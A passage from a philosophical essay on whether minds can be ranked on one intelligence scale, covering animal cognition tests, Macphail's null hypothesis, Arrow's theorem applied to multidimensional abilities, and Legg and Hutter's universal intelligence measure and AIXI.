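Their ranking also fits poorly with the results of Schmitt and colleagues, who found little difference between monkeys and apes. Even between these close relatives, the size of the measured gap depends heavily on the tests.

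MacLean, Hare and colleagues, in *The evolution of self-control* (2014), compared a wider range of animals by giving two tasks to 567 individuals from 36 species. In the cylinder task, an animal learns to take food from the open end of an opaque tube. The experimenter then switches to a transparent tube, and the animal has to keep going around to the end instead of reaching straight for the food. In the A-not-B task, an animal repeatedly finds food in one place, then watches the experimenter move the food and has to resist searching in the old place. The volume of a species' brain predicted its performance better than any other measure they examined, including brain volume relative to body size.

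The relationship between brain volume and self-control does not seem to hold for birds, which weakens the case for using brain volume as a physical scale for comparing minds. *Ravens, New Caledonian crows and jackdaws parallel great apes in motor self-regulation* reports that these birds match great apes at suppressing a useless movement, despite having far smaller brains. Ranking minds by brain size would also place elephants above people, since an elephant's brain is about three times as heavy as a person's.

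The two tasks may also measure less than the term "self-control" suggests. *The comparative science of "self-control"* (2015) argues that they reveal little about how self-control evolved. Self-control usually means turning down a small reward now for a larger one later, whereas the cylinder task only requires an animal to hold back a movement. Parrots are good at waiting for larger rewards, which is why *Are parrots poor at motor self-regulation* asks whether a poor result on the cylinder task shows a weakness in the parrots or in the task. The A-not-B task gives different results. *Self-control has a social role in primates*, a 2025 reanalysis, found that only monkeys and apes did better than guessing, although it had results for just three species of bird.

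### Macphail's null hypothesis

The psychologist Euan Macphail thought that such differences might not reflect differences in intelligence. In *Vertebrate Intelligence* (1985), he proposed that all vertebrates except humans, from goldfish to chimpanzees, have the same intellect. He called this the null hypothesis, the assumption of no difference that scientists should keep until evidence overturns it. Humans might owe their superiority solely to an inborn capacity to acquire language.

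His reason was that an animal can fail a test for many reasons besides a lack of intelligence. It may not see the objects clearly or want the reward enough, or the test may require a movement that is hard for its body. Psychologists call these factors contextual variables. If a monkey solves a problem and a pigeon does not, researchers must rule out all of these factors before concluding that the monkey is more intelligent.

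Studies of pigeons show how easily a test can mislead. In a matching task, an animal sees a sample, such as a circle, and earns food by choosing the same shape from two options. To test whether it has grasped the idea of sameness, experimenters then switch to shapes or colors it has not seen before. Monkeys continue to choose correctly, but in early studies pigeons mostly did not. Colombo and Scarf (2020), in *Are There Differences in "Intelligence" Between Nonhuman Species?*, explain that these studies required few pecks at the sample before the options appeared, which encouraged pigeons to memorize the whole display. When one experimenter required 10 or 20 pecks, pigeons could match new items too.

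Another group's pigeons failed even though the group required 20 pecks. They had been trained with only two items, which can form four different displays (two possible samples, each with the correct option on the left or right). Three items can form twelve displays, which are harder to memorize. Pigeons that trained with three items and 20 pecks did as well with new items as monkeys had. Even honeybees can solve matching tasks and transfer the rule from one sense to another.

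Macphail's hypothesis drew a hostile response. Colombo, Scarf and Zentall (2021), in *The Comparative Psychology of Intelligence*, quote a commentary that called it "merely the epitaph on the head stone of comparative cognition". Macphail would accept a difference between species only if experimenters consistently reported that one of them failed. Thomas objected, in *Overcoming contextual variables, negative results, and Macphail's null hypothesis*, that failures are hard to publish precisely because contextual variables might explain them. *Macphail (1987) Revisited*, which is sympathetic to him, concedes that it may be impossible to disprove the hypothesis, since nobody can be certain of having found the right conditions for testing a species.

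That is a serious weakness. The possibility that a pigeon failed because of the apparatus does not show that it is as intelligent as a monkey. Deaner and colleagues also have a reasonable answer to the problem of contextual variables. Poor eyesight or a distracting apparatus may explain one failure, but it becomes a less likely explanation if the same animals do worse on many unrelated problems. (In one of their procedures macaques beat all three great apes, possibly because the objects were in plexiglass bins, which distract some species. The apes' lead across the other procedures makes this look like an exception.)

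Specific findings also count against Macphail. Primates learn categories faster when a single visual feature determines membership than when they must combine several features, but *Arthropod Intelligence?* notes that pigeons do not. Bastos and Taylor (2020), in *Macphail's Null Hypothesis of Vertebrate Intelligence*, conclude from recent research on birds that intelligence does vary across species.

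Colombo and Scarf accept half of the hypothesis. They find no good evidence that any ability they reviewed is present in one well-studied vertebrate and absent in another, but they think species differ in how carefully an experimenter has to arrange the conditions. A monkey can learn matching with two items and a single response to the sample, whereas a pigeon needs more help. If general intelligence is the ability to reach goals in many kinds of environments, needing less help is a sign of it.

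This is a better way to compare species than asking whether each can pass a test under ideal conditions, but it requires a fair sample of conditions. Most laboratory tasks involve looking at and handling objects, which suits monkeys and people. Lemurs rely more on smell than monkeys, and Deaner and colleagues knew of no data on whether lemurs would outperform monkeys at learning problems that used odors instead of pictures.

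### General factors within a species

Researchers can also look for g in animals by giving several tests to many members of one species. *Differences in cognitive abilities among primates are concentrated on G* (Fernandes, Woodley and te Nijenhuis, 2014) lists rodents, rabbits, raccoons, ravens, pigeons, cats and dogs among the animals in which studies have found a general factor. *General Intelligence in Another Primate* (2009) adds the cotton-top tamarin, a squirrel-sized monkey. In some research on mice, g accounts for 55 to 60 percent of the variation in test scores, which is more than in humans.

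Other evidence for a general factor in animals is much weaker. Marc-Antoine Poirier and colleagues pooled the available studies in 2020 and found that animals' scores on different cognitive tasks had an average correlation of 0.18, compared with 0.45 to 0.50 in people. Herrmann and Call looked for chimpanzees that did consistently well across tasks and found several clusters of abilities instead of one general factor.

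Part of the disagreement comes from the statistics. Researchers often find the weighted total of test scores that captures the most variation and treat it as g. With five tests, this total captures at least 20 percent of the variation even if the tests are unrelated, because any one test makes up a fifth of it. If every pair of tests correlates at 0.18, the total captures 34 percent, while a true common factor would account for only 18 percent. But tests on animals can be noisy. If half of the variation on each test is due to chance, a true correlation of 0.36 will appear as 0.18. Animals may therefore have a stronger g than Poirier's average suggests, though probably still weaker than that of humans.

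But even a strong g within every species would not place the species on a common scale. The table gives invented scores for three rats and three crows on two tests.

| | Maze | Puzzle box |
|---|---|---|
| Rat 1 | 6 | 1 |
| Rat 2 | 7 | 2 |
| Rat 3 | 8 | 3 |
| Crow 1 | 1 | 6 |
| Crow 2 | 2 | 7 |
| Crow 3 | 3 | 8 |

Within each species, the two tests correlate perfectly, so one factor describes all the differences among the rats, and one factor does the same for the crows. Yet every rat beats every crow in the maze and loses to every crow at the puzzle box. Across all six animals, the correlation between the tests is strongly negative (−0.81).

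An animal's g score describes how it compares with others of its own species. If we gave every crow a hundred extra points on both tests, the crows' g scores and the correlation between their tests would stay the same, but every crow would outscore every rat on both. So we can't use the factors found within each species to determine which species is ahead. The factors also may not reflect the same ability, since the general factor in rats could depend on willingness to explore and the one in crows on memory.

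Ranking species requires a factor calculated from differences between species, as in the work of Deaner and colleagues. Simon Reader, Yfke Hager and Kevin Laland also found one by surveying about 4,000 papers for reports of innovation, tool use and similar behavior in 62 primate species. It accounted for 47 percent of the variation in those behaviors and a few other traits, such as the variety of a species' diet. *General Intelligence in Another Primate* says it is still an open question how such a factor relates to the g found within each species. Species averages could rise and fall together across many tests even if the individuals within each species showed no g.

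### Which pairs have an order?

People do not strictly dominate mice, because mice can follow faint scents and hear sounds too high for human ears. But these advantages come mostly from a mouse's senses. If we consider only tasks that an animal has to learn, and give both species information they can perceive, people can learn nearly everything that mice can and a great deal more. Excluding sensory abilities is a choice, but it is easy to defend if the subject is intelligence. On the remaining tasks, people come close to dominating mice, so the ranking hardly depends on how the tasks are weighted.

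Even if a person is more intelligent than an animal, the gap between them may not have a size. Chalmers uses the distance from a mouse to the most intelligent human as a yardstick for superintelligence, but this requires an interval scale, and no test that researchers have given to animals provides one.

Adult humans have a similar lead over chimpanzees on learned, open-ended tasks, with a few possible exceptions such as Ayumu's speed with numerals. Other animals can be harder to rank against each other. Herrmann and colleagues note that dogs do worse than chimpanzees on physical tasks but better on social ones, so we would have to decide how much weight to give social skills before ranking them.

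A crow and an octopus are harder still to compare. Tests of copying and gaze following suit ravens, which interact with other ravens, better than octopuses, which live mostly alone. An octopus can explore a container with eight flexible arms that taste what they touch, while a crow has a beak and two feet. Experimenters could invent tasks that both can attempt, but they would have to choose whether to run them in air or in water, and whether to use objects suited to a beak or to suckers. Unless one animal did better under nearly all of these conditions, the answer to which is more intelligent would depend on the experimenters' choices.

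## Two minds with different strengths: can abilities be added up?

Better tests would help us compare a crow with an octopus, but they would not settle which is more intelligent. Even if we knew exactly how well each animal did at every task, each would do better than the other at some tasks, and we would still have to combine the results into one overall judgment. Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue that nobody can do this without making arbitrary choices.

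### The argument against a single score

Chilson and Schwitzgebel note that a mind can be good at reaching one kind of goal in one kind of environment and bad at reaching another elsewhere, so its intelligence has a great many dimensions. To get a single score, someone has to divide the goals and environments into types, decide how much each type counts, and choose a formula for combining the results. The formula might, for example, give a low score to any mind with a serious weakness in something important, however great its strengths. They argue that no set of choices is the correct one. One model might give a system an intelligence of 3.56, but there will always be another that is about as plausible and gives a very different result.

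How we divide abilities into types affects the score as much as the weights do. If a list consists of arithmetic, drawing and conversation, equal weights make arithmetic a third of the total. If we split arithmetic into addition, subtraction, multiplication and division, its share rises to two thirds. It is also unclear what belongs on the list. Chilson and Schwitzgebel point out that recognizing objects in a cluttered room takes very complex processing, yet it seems to have little in common with solving verbal puzzles. Leaving vision out would exclude a large part of most people's thinking.

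The table shows how much the weights can matter, using invented marks out of ten for three minds and two ways of adding them up.

| | Reasoning | Memory | Social skill | Total, equal weights | Total, reasoning counted twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dora | 9 | 2 | 5 | 16 | 25 |
| Eli | 6 | 8 | 3 | 17 | 23 |
| Fay | 3 | 6 | 9 | 18 | 21 |

With equal weights, Fay comes first and Dora last. Counting reasoning twice reverses the ranking, and that choice could be defended because reasoning helps with many other tasks. All three minds tie at 19 points when reasoning counts a third more than each of the other abilities, and the order reverses above that weight.

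Equal weights are not neutral either, because the result depends on how each test is scored. On a different reasoning test, Dora, Eli and Fay might score 10, 5 and 0 instead of 9, 6 and 3. Their order in reasoning would be the same, but with equal weights Dora would now come first with 17 points and Fay last with 15.

### Ranks and Arrow's theorem

We could try to avoid these problems by ignoring the marks and asking only who is better at more abilities. Dora beats Eli at reasoning and social skill. Eli beats Fay at reasoning and memory. But Fay beats Dora at memory and social skill, so the ranking goes in a circle. The same thing can happen in elections, where it is called Condorcet's paradox.

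In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that the trouble is not limited to majority voting. D’Ambrosio and Hedden (2023), in *Multidimensional Adjectives*, apply his theorem to words such as "healthy", "athletic" and "intelligent", which depend on several dimensions at once. Abilities take the place of voters and minds take the place of candidates. We want a rule that turns the rankings on each ability into an overall ranking, and six conditions seem reasonable:

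- The rule uses only the order of the minds on each ability, not the size of the gaps.
- The overall ranking covers every pair, allowing ties, and never goes in a circle.
- The rule works for every possible combination of rankings.
- A mind that is better at every ability ranks higher overall.
- The order of two minds depends only on how those two perform, not on any third mind.
- No single ability decides every comparison regardless of the others.

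Arrow's theorem implies that no rule can meet all six conditions if there are three or more minds.

The proof is short when there are only two abilities, such as reasoning and memory. Suppose P is better than Q at reasoning but worse at memory, and the rule ranks P higher. Now add R, who is worse than Q at both but still better than P at memory. The rule must rank Q above R, because Q is better at both. It must still rank P above Q, so it must rank P above R. But P is better than R only at reasoning, so the rule has followed reasoning here too. Similar steps show that it follows reasoning in every other comparison, which violates the last condition.

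If the rule had ranked Q above P, memory alone would decide the ranking. A tie between P and Q doesn't avoid this kind of problem, because P would still have to rank above R, and similar steps would then put P above Q after all.

D'Ambrosio and Hedden doubt that words we use so easily are incoherent, so they look for a condition to give up. One candidate is the requirement that a rule for "intelligent" handle every combination of rankings. They note that few people have extremely high verbal intelligence and extremely poor spatial reasoning, so we might not mind if the rule fails for them. But weaker versions of this condition still lead to impossibility results. Dropping it also works poorly for comparing all possible minds, since combinations that are rare among people may be common among other minds.

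Accepting circular comparisons would allow us to use majority rule, though few philosophers accept them. Kenneth May proved in 1952 that majority rule is the only rule based on ranks that treats all voters alike, treats all candidates alike and always responds when a voter's ranking shifts. But D'Ambrosio and Hedden point out that we treat voters alike out of fairness, and we have no duty to be fair to abilities.

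Allowing unranked pairs leads back to dominance, which D'Ambrosio and Hedden think leaves implausibly many pairs unranked. In the earlier example of ten abilities that all correlate at 0.5, dominance would leave 82 percent of pairs of people unranked.

They also consider the linguist Galit Sassoon's suggestion that "intelligent" works by counting the abilities on which someone passes a threshold. With a threshold of 5, Dora, Eli and Fay each pass on two abilities, so they are equally intelligent. But one person can be better than another at every ability and still pass the same number of thresholds.

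The most promising option is to use more information than ranks. If we can compare the size of a gain in memory with the size of a gain in reasoning, we can add up weighted scores and meet all the other conditions. If every ability has a ratio scale, we can instead raise each score to a power that serves as its weight, then multiply the results. This doesn't require comparing units across abilities, because changing the unit of one ability multiplies everyone's result by the same factor.

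Multiplying also penalizes weaknesses more than adding does. With equal weights, the products for Dora, Eli and Fay are 90, 144 and 162, which rank them in the same order as before. If we count reasoning twice by squaring it, the products are 810, 864 and 486, so Eli, who came second under both ways of adding, now comes first.

Different abilities may require different kinds of scale. Reaction time has a ratio scale, but we may only be able to rank essays by quality. Hedden and Nebel, in *Multidimensional Concepts and Disparate Scale Types*, point to an impossibility theorem by Anna Khmelnitskaya for such mixtures of scales.

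Using more information than ranks therefore avoids Arrow's contradiction, but it leaves infinitely many ways to weight the abilities. D'Ambrosio and Hedden conclude that comparisons such as "more intelligent than" are probably often vague.

### When every reasonable weighting agrees

A vague comparison can still have clear cases. D'Ambrosio and Hedden call a comparison determinately true if it holds under every admissible way of combining the dimensions, and determinately false if it holds under none. It is indeterminate if it holds under some but not others.

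Suppose a fourth mind, Gus, scores 8 on all three abilities. He dominates Eli, but Dora beats him at reasoning and Fay beats him at social skill. If we add up weighted marks, Dora can beat Gus only if reasoning gets more than three quarters of the total weight, and Fay can beat him only if social skill gets more than two thirds. Anyone who thinks no ability deserves that much weight should conclude that Gus is more intelligent than all three, although the order of the other three remains open.

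This gives a partial order that ranks many more pairs of minds than dominance does. The ranking also cannot go in a circle, because if one mind beats a second under every reasonable weighting, and the second likewise beats a third, then the first beats the third under all of them. That makes it a better way to understand Bostrom's phrase "virtually all domains" than counting the domains where a machine is ahead. A machine could be worse than people in a few domains and still be more intelligent under every reasonable weighting, if its lead elsewhere is large enough.

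Which of Dora and Eli ranks higher depends on the weights. One answer is that neither is more intelligent and they are not equal either. D'Ambrosio and Hedden prefer to say that one of them is at least as intelligent as the other, but that it is indeterminate which. They argue that such comparisons have blurred boundaries, as "tall" does. If Dora's memory improved in tiny steps until it was far better than Eli's, she would eventually be clearly more intelligent than Eli, but no single step would seem to make the difference. The same comparisons are settled under either answer.

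Chilson and Schwitzgebel rely on this kind of agreement themselves. They accept that chess programs and self-driving cars are narrower than humans "by almost any plausible metric of narrowness". There may always be a Model Y that gives a mind a very different number, but it need not change the order of every pair. Their argument succeeds against a total order, but it is compatible with a partial order that ranks many pairs of minds.

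The parody *On the Impossibility of Supersized Machines* (2017) mocks stronger versions of the argument by applying them to size. Height, weight and volume can also rank two things differently, yet a cargo ship is larger than a person. The analogy makes intelligence seem slightly easier to compare than it is, because these three measures have ratio scales and tend to rise together. Still, having many dimensions does not by itself make a comparison meaningless.

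Weights matter less when abilities are strongly correlated. Suppose there are ten abilities, and scores on each follow a bell curve. One judge averages only the first five, and another averages only the last five. If any two abilities correlate at 0.5, roughly the figure for humans, the judges still agree on who is more intelligent in 81 percent of randomly chosen pairs of people. With a hundred abilities, fifty for each judge, they agree in 94 percent.

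When abilities correlate at 0.18, the average that Poirier and colleagues found in animals, judges who each measure five abilities agree in 68 percent of pairs. If the abilities are unrelated, the judges agree in only half, as expected by chance. The human figure also cannot be applied to comparisons between species, as the invented rats and crows illustrate.

### Familiar and strange minds

The philosopher Susan Schneider thinks that machines are especially likely to combine great strengths with serious weaknesses. Her term "savant system" describes a system that is superhuman in some abilities and falls short of ordinary adults in others, an idea that Chilson and Schwitzgebel build on. She uses "hyperintelligence" for both savant systems and superintelligence. She counts chatbots as savant systems and observes that developers would have to make them worse at some things for them to resemble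 a normal human. Anyone waiting for a machine that acts just like us as a sign that superintelligence is near might therefore be caught off guard.

A defender of the single scale could accept all of this and still say that a machine might reach the human level overall with a very different set of abilities, just as hikers can take different paths up a mountain and all pass the three-quarter mark. Chilson and Schwitzgebel answer that intelligence, unlike a mountain, has no well-defined summit or three-quarter mark.

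They propose sorting minds by how closely they resemble ours instead. An intelligence is familiar if it thinks or acts as we do, and strange otherwise. A dog's intelligence is more familiar to us than an octopus's, and they think AI is the strangest intelligence people have met so far. This distinction is openly centered on humans and does not rank minds as better or worse. A mind that behaves like a person but works differently inside is familiar only outwardly.

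The distinction affects how we should interpret mistakes. Researchers can make an image-recognition program mislabel a picture by altering it in ways people cannot see. If intelligence were a single quantity, one absurd error that no human would make might show that a system was far below us. Chilson and Schwitzgebel reply that optical illusions fool people too, and nobody concludes that humans lack general intelligence. A machine's high IQ score also proves little about its other abilities.

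They also draw two lessons about moral standing, meaning whether a being's interests matter for its own sake. If intelligence itself gives a being moral standing, an AI system could have it without thinking like a human, because it could be highly intelligent in its own way. But if intelligence matters only because it tends to accompany something else, such as the ability to feel, then even great intelligence would be weak evidence of moral standing in a strange mind, where the two might not go together.

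### Is generality a real trait?

Many abilities might still have a common source. The psychologist Steven Pinker accepts that g is useful for studying differences between people but thinks it is irrelevant to AI. In *More AI debate between me and Steven Pinker!*, published by Aaronson, he compares g, much as Shalizi did, to an overall rating of cars, which doesn't explain how engines work. He also compares superintelligence to Superman's powers. We would recognize someone who could fly, see through walls and lift trucks, but no single advanced physiology produces all these powers.

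Aaronson, a computer scientist, replies that a skeptic in the nineteenth century could have raised the same objection to computers, asking why one device should play music, keep a calendar and do difficult calculations. Whether one design can provide many abilities depends on what designs are possible, and the variety of the abilities doesn't settle that. Pinker concedes that we could recognize a superintelligence if we saw one, so he mainly disputes that such a mind could be built, not that it would be more intelligent than us.

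In *Is “general intelligence” a meaningful concept?*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that humans already have a highly general ability to solve problems. A peregrine falcon can dive at 240 miles per hour and a sperm whale can descend miles below the surface, but humans have built machines that carry them faster and deeper. Human ancestors rarely faced an engineering problem harder than making a spear, so they could not have evolved a separate instinct for building submarines. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that the ability to build one must come from something more widely useful.

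Chilson and Schwitzgebel use the same places to make the opposite point, listing the deep sea and the middle of the sky among the environments that would quickly defeat almost all human plans. Both observations are correct because they assume different conditions. A person suddenly placed at the bottom of the sea will drown, but a society with centuries to prepare can send her there in a submarine. How general human intelligence looks therefore depends on how much time, equipment and help from other people we allow.

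Yudkowsky and Soares recommend judging a mind's generality by how much it can learn rather than how much it already knows. They imagine two people who move to a new town. Alice memorizes the route to each place she needs, while Beth studies a map. Alice may be faster on her usual routes, but Beth can find her way anywhere and could even help design another town's streets. Beth's kind of learning is more general because it is useful for more tasks.

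This is a good reason to think that generality is a real trait that comes in degrees. It doesn't show that learning ability is one quantity, since a mind may be quick to learn languages and slow to learn dances. *Is “general intelligence” a meaningful concept?* acknowledges that there is no mature formal theory of generality and no way to quantify the challenges and environments that a formal definition would need. Its examples are also pairs, such as humans and fruit flies, that any reasonable weighting would rank the same way.

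Some people deny that even humans have general intelligence. *Does AI Already Have Human Level Intelligence?* (2026) calls this view coherent but sets it aside. In December 2025, two of the best-known people in AI argued about it publicly. One of them, the Turing Award winner Yann LeCun, called human generality an illusion, according to The Decoder's article *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*. He said that people are specialized, and that they are terrible at chess compared with machines because they cannot hold enough possible moves in memory.

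Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He accepted that any finite system has to specialize to some degree, but argued that brains are approximately Turing machines (idealized computers that can run any program), so in theory they could learn anything computable with enough time, memory and data. As for chess, he found it amazing that humans had invented the game at all.

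Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) answered for LeCun's side in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*. They doubt that brains are approximately Turing machines, and argue that even if they are, people have too little time, memory and attention to handle more than a tiny fraction of possible problems. They say we feel general because we cannot perceive our blind spots. They add that Magnus Carlsen, often considered the greatest chess player ever, is good at chess only by human standards.

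Neither argument helps to compare minds. A patient clerk with unlimited time and paper could carry out any computer program, and so could a cheap computer with unlimited time and memory. In Hassabis's sense, the clerk, the computer and a genius are all equally general. The opposing argument also puts every mind at nearly the same level. There are 1,024 ways to answer ten yes-or-no questions, and the number of rules that assign a yes or a no to each set of answers has 309 digits. Any mind, from a mouse's to a superintelligence's, could learn only a negligible share of these rules.

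A useful comparison must lie between these extremes and measure what a mind can learn with realistic resources. Goldfeder and colleagues propose something close to this when they suggest replacing general intelligence with adaptability, which includes how quickly a system learns new tasks and how wide a range it can learn. That is much like what Yudkowsky and Soares mean by generality, so part of the dispute is about the word "general". Goldfeder and colleagues still need weights, because their ideal system must be able to surpass humans at anything "important", and someone has to decide which tasks are important.

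### Replacing intelligence with specific abilities

Chalmers gives a version of his explosion argument that uses two capacities instead of the notion of intelligence. The first, G, is self-amplifying, meaning that a system with more of it can create systems with proportionately more still. His example is programming ability, since better programmers may be able to write programs that are better programmers than they are. The second, H, is something we care about, such as a particular reasoning ability. If we can create systems with more G than we have, and large enough increases in G always bring some increase in H, then both will explode unless something intervenes.

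The link between G and H can be fairly weak. Suppose G is programming ability, and each generation of machines is 10 percent better at it than the last, on a scale where such percentages are meaningful. G will have increased a hundredfold after 49 generations. If H increases a hundredfold only when G has increased a thousandfold, H will take 73 generations to get there, so the weaker link delays the increase but doesn't prevent it.

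The correlation also only has to hold for one type of system that we can build, not for every possible mind. Chalmers adds that G might increase H indirectly, since a machine that is better at design might be better at creating happy systems even if it is no happier itself.

The argument could still fail if programming ability has little to do with the abilities we care about. Chalmers considers this an open question, and finds a link with scientific ability more plausible than one with happiness. His approach lets us ask about each ability separately, without deciding how much science counts compared with wisdom. But its conclusion is then only that machines will be much better than people at certain things, not that they will be more intelligent.

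The philosopher Daniel Dennett objected that any measure of intelligence humans devise will be so human-centered that it distorts what it is supposed to measure. Chalmers answers that such a measure will at least capture something we care about, so an intelligence explosion by that measure would still matter enormously. He adds that the argument might also work with a less human-centered measure.

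His answer is convincing if the aim is to predict how machines will affect our lives, because our own interests are then a sensible guide to which abilities should count. It is less helpful for comparing a crow with an octopus, because it would rank them by the abilities people value. The octopus might score lower and still be better than the crow at most of what matters to an octopus.

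## Any two agents: Legg and Hutter's universal measure

In *Universal Intelligence*, the computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter (2007) made the best-known attempt to measure intelligence without relying on human values. They used the theory of computation to turn the informal definition of general intelligence, the ability to reach goals in many kinds of environments, into a formula. The formula gives one number to every possible agent, whether a fly, a person or a chess program.

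### Building the formula

An agent is anything that chooses actions, and an environment is anything that responds to them. After each action, the environment sends back an observation and a reward from 0 to 1. In one example, an agent guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads. The guess is the action, the coins are the observation, and a correct guess earns a reward of 1. With fair coins, the agent should always guess one head. If the coins are biased, a good agent will notice and change its guess.

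Rewards give the agent a goal without using language, much as a trainer teaches a dog with treats. A chess environment can reward winning and a maze can reward reaching the exit, so the same signal can represent very different goals.

The rewards are then added up, but their timing matters. Suppose one agent quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 per turn. Another explores for 80 turns, earning only 0.2 per turn, and then earns 1 per turn. After 100 turns the first has about 90 points and the second has 36, but after 640 turns the second takes the lead. Legg and Hutter let each environment determine how much early success counts. They allow only environments whose total reward never exceeds 1, so an environment can favor quick success by giving most of its reward early. An agent's value in an environment, V, is the total reward it earns there, averaged over chance events.

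The formula covers every environment a computer could simulate. There are infinitely many, so they cannot all have the same weight. Simpler environments get more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. An intelligent person asked to continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 will say 10, although a more complicated rule produces the same four numbers and then 58. Giving simple environments more weight rewards agents, on average, for thinking this way.

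The complexity of an environment μ, written K(μ), is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. A trillion zeros have low complexity, because a short program can print zero a trillion times. A trillion random digits usually have no description much shorter than themselves. Each extra bit halves an environment's weight, so the weight is 2^(−K(μ)). The universal intelligence of an agent π is then

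Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ),

where the sum runs over all the environments. If one environment's shortest program is ten bits longer than another's, it counts 1,024 times less.

Legg and Hutter argue that their measure ranks simple agents sensibly. Deep Blue, the computer that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov, scores very low because it gets little reward outside chess. A basic program that records which actions have led to reward would score higher, and more memory and some planning would improve it further. They do not know where people would rank. Much of the human brain is specialized for human senses, so they suggest that a person's score might not be very high compared with those of some learning algorithms. Nobody can calculate an agent's score exactly, because no program can work out K for every environment.

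### The best possible agent

The agent with the highest score is AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter had already described. It starts with every program that might be running its environment and gives shorter programs more weight. After each observation, it discards the programs that would have produced something else. It then calculates every possible plan's expected reward across the remaining programs and takes the first step of the best plan.

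No computer could run AIXI, but one could approximate its choices with ever longer calculations. In *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012), Hutter calls it a mathematical "solution" of the AI problem, but says it is more a formal definition than an algorithm. AIXI also starts with no knowledge of any particular world. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) remarks that nobody would want to ride in a car driven by AIXI. Google's self-driving system would be safer because it starts with knowledge about roads.

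No agent can score above 1 on this measure, because the weights of all the environments add up to at most 1, and so do the rewards within each environment. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, add that no agent can score exactly 0 or 1, because some environments always give no reward and others always give the maximum. A machine therefore could not be ten times as intelligent as a person who scored 0.1.

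Ratios between scores mean little because zero is not a natural starting point. With some weights, an agent acting at random scores 0.5. If two other agents score 0.6 and 0.7, the second score is 17 percent higher than the first but twice as far above chance. Differences are easier to interpret because they are differences in expected reward. The measure is therefore at least an interval scale once the environments and weights are fixed.

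### Changing the computer

The length of a program depends on the computer that runs it. Legg and Hutter measure the length of every program on one universal Turing machine, which they call the reference machine. Choosing a different reference machine can reverse the ranking of two agents.

Suppose there are only two environments. "Same" rewards an agent for repeating its last action, and "Change" rewards it for doing something different. One agent, the repeater, usually starts by repeating its actions, while the other, the switcher, usually starts by varying them. Each can learn the other's habit, but loses some reward while learning. The reference machine has a built-in instruction for checking whether two things are equal, which makes the program for Same shorter. The figures in the table are invented.

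| Environment | Shortest program | Weight | Repeater's V | Switcher's V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same | 2 bits | 1/4 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Change | 4 bits | 1/16 | 0.4 | 0.8 |

The repeater scores 0.8/4 + 0.4/16 = 0.225, and the switcher scores 0.4/4 + 0.8/16 = 0.15. Suppose a second machine has a built-in instruction for checking whether two things differ, so that the program lengths swap. The repeater then scores 0.15 and the switcher 0.225, which makes the switcher rank as more intelligent although neither agent has changed.

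A well-known theorem limits how much K depends on the choice of universal machine. Any universal machine can imitate any other by using a translation program, so for any two machines there is a constant *c* such that the length of the shortest program for anything differs by at most *c* bits between them. This makes K a good measure of the complexity of long files, because a difference of 100 bits hardly matters in a file of a million bits. But the shortest programs carry most of the weight in universal intelligence, and for them a few bits matter a great deal.

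A difference of *c* bits can multiply or divide a weight by 2^*c*. In the worst case, one agent's score shrinks by that factor while the other's grows by it, so the theorem guarantees their order only if one scores more than 4^*c* times as much as the other. In the example *c* is 2, so the repeater would have needed more than 16 times the switcher's score, but it had only 1.5 times. If *c* were 100, the required ratio would have 61 digits. Two agents' scores are unlikely to differ that much, because some environments give every agent the full reward regardless of what it does.

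Leike and Hutter proved that for any version of AIXI, there is a reference machine on which it scores almost 0 while other agents score almost 1. The proof uses a machine that gives nearly all the weight to an environment in which AIXI's first action leads to "hell", where the reward is always 0, and any other first action leads to "heaven", where it is always 1. Conversely, for any agent that a computer can run, even one that does nothing, there is a machine on which it scores almost as high as possible.

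AIXI itself can also go wrong if its reference machine is bad. Leike and Hutter construct machines that make it expect hell if it ever breaks a given rule. AIXI then obeys the rule as long as it expects some minimum reward from obeying. For example, such a machine can make AIXI predict only a third of the digits in a sequence of zeros and ones correctly, while random guessing would get half right. Such machines don't have to be very exotic. If the minimum is a thousandth of the maximum reward, ordinary programs need at most ten extra bits on the rigged machine.

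An agent that only makes predictions recovers from a bad choice of machine, because it gets evidence whatever it predicts. AIXI has to act to get evidence, so if it is sure that an action leads to hell, it never tries the action and never finds out that it was wrong.

### Why environments need weights

Treating all environments equally does not avoid the problem. The no-free-lunch theorems of David Wolpert and William Macready imply that any two methods of solving problems do equally well when averaged over every possible problem with equal weights.

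For example, suppose an agent sees the first two digits of a three-digit string of zeros and ones, and has to predict the third. There are eight possible strings. For each pair of opening digits, one string continues with 0 and one with 1, so any rule for predicting the third digit is right for exactly four of the eight, and all agents tie. To rank agents, we have to say that some strings matter more or are more likely than others.

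Some critics have concluded from the no-free-lunch theorems that universal intelligence is impossible. Legg and Hutter reply that the theorems do not apply to their measure because it weights environments unequally. This is correct, but it means that the ranking of agents depends entirely on the weights.

Ranking agents by dominance needs no weights, but it does not work here either. Leike and Hutter proved that no agent dominates any other across all computable environments. If two agents ever act differently, there is an environment that leads both to the point where they diverge, then rewards one forever and gives the other nothing. Another environment does the reverse. A universal machine that gives nearly all the weight to one of these environments ranks the agent rewarded there higher. So if every universal machine is an acceptable choice, no comparison between agents that behave differently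 holds under all of them.

### The search for a natural machine

The obvious reply is that such machines are rigged and we should use only natural ones. Legg and Hutter suggest limiting the complexity of the reference machine. They expect that switching from one simple machine to another would make little difference for highly intelligent agents. This is plausible, but they have no proof.

Leike and Hutter agree that their own machines are unnatural, but "natural" is hard to define. In one attempt, Markus Müller imagined universal machines simulating one another at random, with shorter translation programs making a simulation more likely. If each machine appeared a stable share of the time in the long run, the shares could measure naturalness. However, he found that no stable shares exist. Another proposal requires short translation programs to and from some ordinary machine, but someone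 still has to choose that machine.

One can also make AIXI explore more, which helps it overcome a bad start. This improves the agent rather than the measure, and can require AIXI to take actions that, by its own estimate, will probably lose it a great deal of reward.

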